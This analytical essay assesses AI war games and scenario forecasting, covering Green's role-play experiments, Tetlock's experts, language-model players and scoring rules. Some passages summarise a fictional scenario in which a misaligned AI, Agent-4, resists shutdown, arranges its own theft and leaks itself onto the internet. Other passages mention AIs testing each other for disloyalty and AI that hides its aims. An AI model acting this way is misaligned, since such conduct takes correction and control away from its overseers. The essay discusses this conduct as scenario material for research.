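Green used six real conflicts in 2002, and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more. They ranged from one employee's complaint about her pay grade to a dispute over the water of the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war in 1975. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting scholar at the Wharton School, had already used four of them in his own research. The descriptions of the conflicts came from sources such as newspaper reports, a book of marketing cases and a television documentary, and people involved in two of the disputes checked the descriptions. Green usually changed the names so that participants would not recognise the case.

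Most of the role-players were university students. Each read a description of one role and agreed to stay in it before reading about the conflict. The players formed groups with one person for each role and met, formally or in private, until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. In a nurses' pay dispute, a mediator stepped in if the union and the managers had not agreed after 30 minutes. When a group finished, its players chose the decision that matched theirs from a printed list.

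Other participants received the same descriptions and lists but had nobody to negotiate with. Some were students using their unaided judgement, and others were specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Green wrote to 558 game theorists for the first study, and 21 sent forecasts. Before giving talks on the subject, he and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, students and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-play and 30% for unaided students.

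The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts from both studies combined.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand more public support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
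| One US telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play came first in all eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the chance of role-play beating the game theorists in all eight would be 1 in 256.

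The table leaves out a ninth conflict, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful medicine. It was the only conflict that game theorists predicted better than role-play did, with 84% correct against 76%. Green dropped it in 2005 because Armstrong had argued that it involved no interaction between opposing parties, since nobody played the consumers. The argument is reasonable, but the exclusion removed the game theorists' best result. It makes little difference to the comparison, since the averages over all nine conflicts are 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-play.

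A single role-play group was still wrong almost four times in ten. When Green instead used the most common decision among all the groups that played a conflict, the forecast was right in seven of the eight cases, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave in completely and the role-players most often chose something close to that. Running more groups helps when groups are more likely to reach the real decision than any other, but it makes a wrong forecast look more certain when most groups lean towards the wrong decision.

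### Acting and merely thinking

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) used nine conflicts to test the common advice that people in a conflict should imagine themselves in the other side's position. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

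The most likely explanation is that each move in a negotiation depends on how the other side reacted to the last one. Someone thinking alone has to guess those reactions, and may assume both sides are more reasonable than they are. Schelling had defended crisis games for much the same reason, and these results support his argument better than the SIGMA games do.

Having a role may also change how a player reads the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people who read identical papers about a legal dispute disagreed about what a fair judgment would be, depending on whether they expected to act for the complainant or the defendant. This bias could make role-players better forecasters of a dispute because the real parties share it, even though it makes the parties themselves poor forecasters. The role-play experiments can't separate the effect of this bias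 from the effect of interaction, because the people who only thought about the roles had neither a side to defend nor an opponent.

### How far to trust the 62%

Two of the several commentaries that the *International Journal of Forecasting* published with Green's first study suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that his critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion, but he also tested the suggestion. For his 2005 study, he chose three new conflicts that resembled those game theorists had themselves tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier conflicts to 39% on the new ones, while role-play's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 63%.

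This was a good response to the criticism, though the studies compare role-play with game theorists more than with game theory. Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, and most spent less than 40 minutes on a conflict. Those who spent longer or had more experience did no better.

Eight or nine conflicts are also a small sample. The 105 role-play groups show fairly well what students do in these particular disputes, but are much weaker evidence about disputes in general. The selection of conflicts may also matter, because researchers find them in newspapers and casebooks, which favour surprising outcomes. In three of the eight conflicts, the unaided students did worse than guessing, which suggests that most people would not expect the real decision. Role-play led by 55% to 11% in those three, compared with 66% to 43% in the other five. If surprising conflicts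 are overrepresented, the average exaggerates the benefit of role-play, but a lead of 23 points would still be valuable. Green made a similar check on the game theorists and found that role-play reduced their errors by about as much in the conflicts they found easy as in those they found hard.

For six of the eight conflicts, somebody compiled the printed list of options after the dispute was over, when it was easy to include the real decision. Role-players also knew the options before they started. Having the lists can't explain why they beat the other forecasters, who had the same ones, but it probably makes 62% too high an estimate for an open-ended game. In January 2026, for example, a person listing possible outcomes of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could easily have left out the supply-chain label.

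Even when forecasters choose from a list of options, it can be hard to say whether a forecast came true. Green asked five people to rate each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1, which is the same ranking as when forecasts are marked right or wrong.

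A few of the role-play forecasts also relied partly on ordinary judgement, because groups that ran out of time recorded what they thought they would have decided. Two such groups in the nurses' dispute, made up of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators, argued for an hour and a half without agreeing. Both then recorded the correct decision.

The most serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from two people who favoured the method. Of the 158 role-plays in Green's 2002 study, 119 came from Armstrong's earlier research. Armstrong also assessed the study for the journal. His *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) judged that Green had done it competently and noted that forecasting studies rarely find improvements this large. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of reasonable methods for forecasting such decisions apart from his own and Armstrong's, and the two also ran the 2011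 experiment on role thinking. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, and Green published his materials and reported results that were awkward for him, such as the drug case. But other researchers should find an effect this large easy to reproduce, and a replication by sceptics, using conflicts that are still unresolved, would be more useful than another study by the same team.

Role-play should also have to beat the best simple alternative, not just students' guesses. In Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, experts' unaided forecasts were little better than novices', and neither group did much better than chance. Forecasters do better when they recall similar past conflicts and reason from how those ended. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, this method was right 45% of the time. Role-play's advantage over it is 17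 points, compared with 31 over students' guesses.

### Tetlock's experts and the futures of Canada

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock obtained results that seem to conflict with Green's. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years. Those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Tetlock then had some of his experts imagine a wide range of futures in detail, a technique that consultants recommend for reducing overconfidence.

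Collins describes one of these exercises in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When Tetlock asked the experts only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. The experts then gave probabilities for many more specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

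Suppose, for example, that an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then considers four ways it might break up. Each makes a plausible story, so she gives each a 12% chance, which adds up to 48%. If she leaves the chance of staying together at 80%, her total is 128%. Scaling everything down to total 100% makes the chance of a break-up 48 ÷ 128, or about 38%. That is nearly twice her original figure, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. The result would have been different if the organiser had listed three ways or six.

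Scaling didn't correct the real forecasts either. Collins reports that foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs after the adjustment. Bryan Caplan, describing the same experiments at Econlib (2006), adds that Tetlock ran a second exercise on the Japanese economy. He also says that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities partly protected them.

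Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, because the total can't exceed 100%. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on outcomes in only two countries. In 1995 Quebec voters rejected independence by about one percentage point. If slightly more had voted for it, the experts who had persuaded themselves that the chance of a break-up was high might have looked more accurate.

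### One choice or many futures

Green's and Tetlock's results are compatible because their participants did different things. Each of Green's role-play groups had to choose one option, and no player had to estimate how likely it was. If six of ten groups choose a strike, its share is 60%, and the shares for all the options add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts imagined one future after another and judged the probability of each, so vivid stories could push the total above 100%.

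War games can involve both role-playing and forecasting. Players who decide whether to share a warning with a rival government are role-playing, much like Green's students. When the facilitator asks them in the debrief how likely such a crisis is, they are closer to Tetlock's experts, and they have just spent several hours on a single vivid scenario. Levine worried in 1964 that people would mistake a vivid game for evidence. The officials in the SIGMA games didn't, but Tetlock's results suggest that open-minded specialists, whom organisers of AI games tend to invite, might.

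Tetlock did not test war games, so this is an inference, but organisers could easily check it. They could ask players before and after the game for the probability of every possible outcome, not only the one they played, and require the probabilities to add up to 100%. Tetlock later proposed with Peter Scoblic that planners combine scenarios with probability forecasts.

### Language models as players

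Green recommended repeating a role-play about ten times, which is hard when the players are senior officials. Software players would remove that difficulty if they chose as people do. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions. Describing the simulated players differently, even as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the models' choices.

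Hogan and Brennen got a more encouraging result in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), using Snow Globe, their platform for language-model war games. The models in Lamparth's game had chosen from menus, while those in Snow Globe described their actions in their own words. Two models played the leaders of invented countries that wanted the same province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if that required a war (a hawk), and ran each combination 20 times. Two doves went to war in one of their 20 games, a dove and a hawk in four, and two hawks in 14.

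The difference between one war and 14 is far too large to be luck, so the models responded to their descriptions. But a hawk's description practically stated that war was acceptable, so a model that started more wars may only have been following instructions. A language model also acted as the facilitator, turning the leaders' plans into a story of what happened next. It was instructed to include unexpected consequences, so some of the wars may have come from the facilitator's story. Hogan and Brennen advise against putting much trust in the exact frequencies, and they did not compare the results with human players or real crises.

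Large numbers of runs can make such results look more reliable than they are. Suppose a model playing a president orders an attack in 70% of games, while real presidents would do so in 20% of such situations. A thousand runs would estimate the model's rate to within about three percentage points, but that rate would still be 50 points too high. The same model plays every game, whereas even ten groups of students contain different people.

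Lamparth's findings may no longer hold, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than those of late 2026. Organisers are already using newer models, and CSIS used them to play the Chinese side in Red Kraken. Such an agent is probably a tougher and better-informed opponent for American players than most of their colleagues would be. That helps with training, but it doesn't show that the agent would make the same choices as China's leaders. A more capable model could even be a worse stand-in for them if it avoids the mistakes that tired or frightened leaders make.

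Researchers could test this by adapting Green's experiments, giving language models the same roles as human groups and comparing both groups' decisions with the real one. They would need new disputes that were still undecided when the models played, because current models may have been trained on accounts of Green's conflicts and his results.

### From nurses' pay to superintelligence

The experiments support using role-play to predict a decision that people will soon make in an existing dispute. Armstrong (2001), in *Role playing*, concluded that the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was close to this kind of case, with two sides, a known demand and a deadline. Ten groups of students could have acted it out in an afternoon. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict take about 50 hours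 of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description of the conflict.

Players in AI war games usually have a much harder task. There may be four or more teams, and each round depends on the last. If role-play predicted each of four successive decisions correctly 62% of the time, independently, it would predict all four correctly only about 15% of the time. Green's groups also worked from descriptions of situations that had occurred, whereas a briefing about 2027 or 2028 may be wrong about who leads the race or how fast AI is improving.

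The findings about human roles probably apply fairly well to AI war games. Students could stand in for steel executives and union negotiators, perhaps because students also know what an insulting offer feels like. Choosing players to fit their roles made no clear difference in the steel case. Eight groups had a "natural leader" as chairman and people good with numbers in the financial posts. They made five correct forecasts, and the nine other groups also made five. This small sample suggests that an AI game doesn't need a former president to play the president. The player who heads an AI company may need a better briefing, because that role's aims are less familiar to most players.

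These experiments don't show that a person can predict a superintelligence by playing one. Every role in Green's conflicts was that of a human, and he could compare the players' decisions with what the real people had done. A person playing a misaligned AI brings human patience, fear and ambition to the role, but the real system may have none of them. A current language model would at least be an AI, but it isn't the future system either, and it might just repeat what people have written about dangerous machines. The AI's moves are still useful because they put pressure on the people playing presidents and company heads. Organisers can treat those moves as part of the situation, like an event in the briefing, and look for evidence in how the human characters respond.

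## How events can differ from every rehearsed scenario

Even if players choose exactly as real leaders would, their choices are a poor forecast if those leaders never face the situation in the game. Events can differ from rehearsed scenarios in at least five ways, and designers can do more about some of them than others.

| How events differ | Example | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody imagined the event | Japanese pilots make kamikaze attacks | Invite people who think differently, and accept that gaps will remain |
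| Familiar events happen with other actors or in another order | An American model, Claude Mythos Preview, brings the kind of surprise that RAND's players got from China | Replay the game with a different cast |
| The pace is different | AI develops at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027* | Replay it with a different timetable |
| The game can't represent a factor | The UK goes into a Covid-19 lockdown, but Cygnus started too late in its pandemic for players to try stopping the virus | Change the rules or the starting point |
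| People change course because they rehearsed | The US Navy gives up its dash to Manila | Nothing, since this may be the purpose of the game |

Changing a few assumptions about the actors can turn a scenario into a quite different story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) starts from AI 2027 and makes two main changes, along with a few smaller ones. First, OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, because the real race looked more like that by early 2026. Second, Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, fights back when its position is in danger, whereas in AI 2027's slowdown ending the company shuts it down. In the new story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. After the president orders its shutdown, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments.

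### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 differed from expectations in several of these ways at once. Forecasters had made numerical forecasts of it beforehand, so we can say how surprising it was.

Many of those forecasts concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat. That was three years after the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and Todd gives their median as about 2054, which is, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than the earlier estimate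 despite another year of AI progress.

Forecasters who specialise in such questions expected it sooner. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035 for an AI to do it independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, and many of them cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was within a year and a half of solving one. Sceptics replied that school olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts.

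The results then came within a few months of each other. On 19 July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the company's figures. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and it counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research at this level.

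The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, came next. It dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). In October AI proved a weaker version, and human experts worked through the proof (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The Lean proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Only 16 months earlier, the big news had been that AI could match the world's best school pupils (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

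Forecasters who gave AI a low probability of success by 2027 will score well even if September's news astonished them, because the question's rules make the answer for that date "no". The Clay Institute has to accept the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Dan Mayland, who has an excellent forecasting record, cites these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* to explain why he gave AI a 40% chance by 2030 but only 2% by 2027. Todd, who had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, still calls his estimate "woefully off".

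FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, has no such waiting period. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the test by the end of 2030.

The published AI exercises gave little warning. None of Intelligence Rising's twelve storylines is about mathematics, nor are Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Viral Uplift or FlowGPT. RAND's format makes such a development hard to include because players assume that technology outside the crisis is much as it is today.

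At least one written scenario did include AI solving a Millennium problem. In February 2025, the blogger L Rudolf L imagined Google DeepMind doing this, almost entirely with AI, in 2025 or 2026. He was right about the date but wrong about the company, and the same was more or less true of Hassabis. The AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, written around the start of 2026, had AI progressing too slowly. In it, OpenBrain unveils "the world's best automated researcher from biology to mathematics" in early 2027, months after the real proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

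People had imagined AI solving Millennium Prize problems, and survey designers had written questions about it. Most of them misjudged the pace and the order. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected such a solution to be among the last things AI would manage, but AI solved one of the problems before it had any large effect on economic growth or employment.

The practical consequences were also hard to foresee. In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI's mathematical advances had little immediate effect outside mathematics. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Less than two months later, the US government was warning the public about mathematical flaws that AI companies had found in encryption. A game about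 AI mathematicians could have led players to that problem if one of them knew some cryptography.

### The list nobody can write

In his 1964 defence of crisis games, Schelling argued that no one can list the things that would never occur to him, however intelligent he is and however long he works on the list. He has to think of an event before he can list it, and by then it has occurred to him. This limit applies to every scenario writer.

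Schelling saw this as a reason to play against an independent opponent, but the argument applies to a group as well as to one person. If no player, designer or facilitator thinks of an event, it won't happen in the game. Rolling dice for random events doesn't help much. Dice can produce a combination that nobody planned, such as an election during a chip shortage, but only from a table of events that somebody has already written.

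The argument proves that every list may have gaps, but not how large or important those gaps are. Many damaging surprises were things that somebody had thought of and set aside. The Newport players considered surprise attacks, and British officials discussed quarantine four years before they needed it. AI researchers predicted when machines would solve great mathematical problems and were almost 30 years out. To address this kind of mistake, organisers could ask every player before a game to name one development they had rejected as too unlikely, and then play a round in which it happens. This might well have led players to consider an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis, though it wouldn't have led them to foresee the kamikaze.

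### 59,049 futures

Even if designers thought of every factor that matters, they could play only a tiny share of the combinations. Suppose they describe the future of AI with ten factors, such as the number of leading companies, the size of the leader's lead, the president's attitude and the reliability of safety tests. If each factor can take three values, there are 59,049 combinations. Even if each of Intelligence Rising's 43 games had covered a different combination, together they would have covered less than one in a thousand.

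An eleventh factor would triple the number to 177,147. If nobody has thought of that factor, the designers will probably leave it at its present value in every game.

The number of possible combinations exaggerates the difficulty, because some are nearly impossible and many others would lead to the same decisions. Designers therefore concentrate on a few factors. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* builds five scenarios, with two endings each, mainly on whether AI research carried out by AI leads to rapid progress and whether one actor dominates or several compete. These two questions give only four combinations, which a planner can keep in mind. But each scenario then needs hundreds of further details to become a story. In *Plateau*, for instance, AI progress levels off further in late 2026, when AI actually proved the Riemann hypothesis. The centre didn't present this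 scenario as the most likely future, and chose its scenarios partly for their variety.

Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to be entirely true. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, though, 18 of the 20 will be true, and there is an 87% chance that at least 17 will be. So even an excellent forecaster's detailed scenario will usually be wrong somewhere. An independent tracker found 53 predictions in *AI 2027*. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that they all would is less than 1%.

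The claims in a real scenario are rarely independent. If fast AI progress makes most of them true together and slow progress makes them false together, the whole scenario is more likely than 12%, though it can't be more likely than its least likely claim.

A scenario can still be useful even if some of its claims are false, because people rarely act on all of them. If a plan depends on only three of the 20 claims, there is a 73% chance that all three are true. The emergency bill that British officials drafted after Cygnus depended on only one claim, that a severe pandemic would come. But a single false claim can ruin a plan that depends on it. A company that has prepared to pause for three months because it had a six-month lead in a game will have to reconsider if its real lead is three weeks.

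### Playing something cleverer than yourself

AI games are also limited because a person has to play a character that is supposed to be more intelligent than anyone at the table, and that person can only make moves that people think of. After playing the AI, Adler admitted that he was not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

Players can sometimes anticipate how people would respond to an AI's achievement without knowing how the AI would do it. In a 2025 game, a player could have announced that her AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis without knowing any of the proof. The other players could still have reacted sensibly, because competitors and governments would respond mainly to the fact that an AI could prove it. Similarly, a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict the moves.

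The AI's method matters a lot when the other players have to respond to it. If the AI's player announces that the AI has gained control of an army, the generals learn little about defending themselves until somebody explains how it did so. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, two AIs test each other for disloyalty, partly with tests that no human team could have designed without help, so the story's writers can't say what those tests are. Agent-4's scheme to let thieves steal it is much more detailed, but human writers thought of it.

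Facilitators can work around this by letting the player state what the AI wants to achieve, then deciding or rolling dice to determine whether it succeeds. The AI can then do things that its player could never have planned. But its success now depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks such an AI would be, so the players learn the facilitator's opinion. Giving the AI's player several advisers and more time between rounds would leave the planning to the players and make the AI somewhat cleverer, though still far less capable than a superintelligence.

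People will usually play the AI too weakly, so a win for the AI is more informative than a win for the humans. If a person playing the AI wins with a plan that would plausibly work, a cleverer AI could have used the same plan. If the humans win, as they did easily in the Plan A game, they may only have beaten another person who had an afternoon to think. A win for the AI is still imperfect evidence, because the players defending against it also had only an afternoon, and a generous facilitator may have let a poor plan succeed.

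### Whether the details matter

Organisers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that a few pressures, such as fear of falling behind or dependence on what companies tell the government, may recur in almost any version of events and matter more than the details. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that many of the dynamics in its story about competing AIs would be similar in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast AI takes off than on when it does.

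The Newport games partly support this reply, because the lack of dry docks doomed the dash to Manila no matter which battles the officers fought on the way. The pressures in an AI race may be less dependable, since they come from people's fears and beliefs rather than from geography.

If adding two competitors and a more defiant AI changes the AI Futures Project's story so much, those details must matter, even if the date doesn't. Designers could find out which details matter by changing one at a time. Suppose that company heads refuse to pause in 18 of 20 games when they lead by one month. If they also refuse in 17 of 20 games when they lead by six months, the pressure to race seems to work regardless of the lead. If they refuse in only six, the size of the lead matters a great deal, and anyone who expects the pressure to race to prevent a pause will often be wrong. The story can't show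 which details matter in real games, because its writers changed several at once and also chose how every character responded.

Real events could also count against the reply if people regularly did the opposite of what the players did under a pressure the organisers had named. The NSA's reported request for a pause may be one example, because fear of China favoured caution rather than speed. It would take a run of such exceptions to refute a claim about what usually happens. The test also works only if the organisers have said in advance what the pressure will make people do, because "companies feel pressure to race" is true whether a company races or reluctantly pauses.

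The reply could also fail if the players were right about every pressure but something else decided the outcome. For instance, whether an AI is misaligned will depend largely on how training works, which players can't discover by role-playing political leaders. A reckless race might still end well if ordinary training produces trustworthy AI, while two cautious governments with a good agreement might still lose control if it produces AI that hides its aims.

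## How to judge a scenario that is not a probability forecast

A detailed scenario will almost always be wrong somewhere, so a grader who requires all of it to come true will fail even excellent work, while one who looks for resemblances afterwards will pass nearly everything. A fair grader needs a standard between these two, and has to do most of the work of setting it before the events happen.

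### Preparing a scenario for grading

1. Save a dated copy of the text and leave it alone.
2. Split it into single claims that can each be true or false.
3. Mark each claim as a design input or a player output.
4. Write down what would make each claim true, by what date, and which source will decide.
5. Ask informed people who haven't seen the scenario how likely each claim is. Their answers are the baseline.
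6. When the date arrives, give the grading to people who had no part in the scenario or the game.

The invented game set in March 2028, in which China's leader offered talks and ordered a theft, might produce these claims:

| Claim | Where it came from | What would make it true by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese company is six months behind the American leader | Design input | A named index of AI ability shows a gap of five to seven months |
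| The president refuses to make American companies pause | Player output | A company publicly asks for a compulsory pause and the White House rejects it |
| China offers talks while ordering a theft | Player output | Within three months of each other, China publicly proposes talks on limiting AI and the US government accuses it of stealing an AI model |
| The theft succeeds | The die, at the designers' odds | The company confirms that it lost the model |

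These rules don't quite match the game, because they have to use events that people can see and grade. The president's player refused the pause in a private conversation, and a real theft could stay secret for years.

Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, recommends the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

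Even careful grading rules can fail. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer. Another gave forecasters a revenue figure that was four months out of date. Starting values can also be revised later. After *AI 2027* came out, Lifland and colleagues lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research at the time of publication, which partly explains why progress on this measure looked so slow. A grader should therefore save the starting values along with the scenario's text.

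Independent graders matter most when a claim is partly true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year, never edits them, and publishes a reason for each grade. It grades the predictions itself and advises readers to be suspicious of the "partials". It graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count for nothing, 45% if they count for half, and 70% if a generous grader counts them as hits.

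Splitting claims into parts also removes some of this discretion. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. In 2019 it graded this prediction as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A grader could score the event, its date and the actor separately. For example, a scenario can correctly predict an AI hacking breakthrough but attribute it to the wrong country.

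All this is tedious for a scenario with 50 claims. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes forecasting questions and settles them automatically. Grading with software like this avoids relying on someone with a reputation to protect, though people would still need to check a sample of the grades.

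### Two ways to score a probability

If the authors give a probability for each claim, a grader can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The original version of the score adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every number. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that an American intelligence research agency used this version in a large forecasting tournament it ran from 2011 to 2015. According to Scoblic's slides, the top 2% of forecasters averaged 0.25 in the tournament's first year. That is a good result, because always saying 50% would have scored 0.5.

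The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower logarithmic score is again better. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 90% scores 0.11, one who gave it 50% scores 0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6. A forecaster who called it impossible gets an infinite score. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so it penalizes misplaced certainty less.

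Under both scores, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, without exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of q, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest, and so best, when q is 0.7.

In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent thought it 60% likely that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity in 2025, 30% likely for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% likely for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Counting each forecast above 50% as correct would give two out of three, but three questions are far too few to judge anybody by either method.

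### A vague claim and a specific one

Suppose a scenario about 2028 makes two claims. One is that a foreign government will try to steal secrets from an American AI company. The other is the claim about China from the invented game, which again counts as true if there is a public offer of talks and an American accusation of theft within three months. The scenario's author gives the vague claim a 99% chance and the specific one 40%. Informed people who haven't read the scenario give them 95% and 5%. Both come true.

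| | Vague claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Author's Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.36 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Author's improvement | 0.0024 | 0.5425 |
| Author's logarithmic score | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Baseline's logarithmic score | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Author's improvement | 0.04 | 2.08 |

Compared with the baseline, the specific claim is the better forecast, even though the author's scores alone make the vague claim look better. Everybody expected the attempted theft, and hardly anybody expected the rest. The author also risked a much worse score than the baseline's. If the specific claim had been false, the author's Brier score would have been 0.16 and the baseline's 0.0025.

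Most scenarios don't give probabilities, but a grader can still compare each claim with a baseline, the probability b that informed people give it. The scenario scores 1 − b if the claim is true and −b if it is false. A vague claim with a baseline of 95% therefore adds 0.05 if true, while a specific claim with a baseline of 5% adds 0.95. The total score is the number of true claims minus the number expected from the baseline. A cautious scenario with 20 claims at 70% each would be expected to get 14 right, so getting 15 right scores 1. A bold scenario with 20 claims at 20% each would be expected to get four right, so getting nine right scores 5, even though 11 of its claims were false.

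An author who knows no more than the forecasters who set the baseline will average zero under this rule, whether the claims are bold or safe. A lucky author can still get a high total, especially if many of the claims depend on the same fact.

### Why 24 games out of 30 is not 80%

Organisers who have played a game many times may be tempted to use their counts as probabilities. If China's leader orders a theft in 24 of 30 games, the 80% describes the players. To get the probability of a real attempt, a forecaster also needs to know how likely the situation in the briefing is, and what China would do otherwise:

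P(theft) = P(theft in the game's situation) × P(that situation) + P(theft otherwise) × P(any other situation)

Suppose real leaders would choose exactly as the players did, so that the chance of an attempt in the game's situation is 80%. If that situation has only a 10% chance of arising, and the chance of an attempt otherwise is 30%, the overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 35%.

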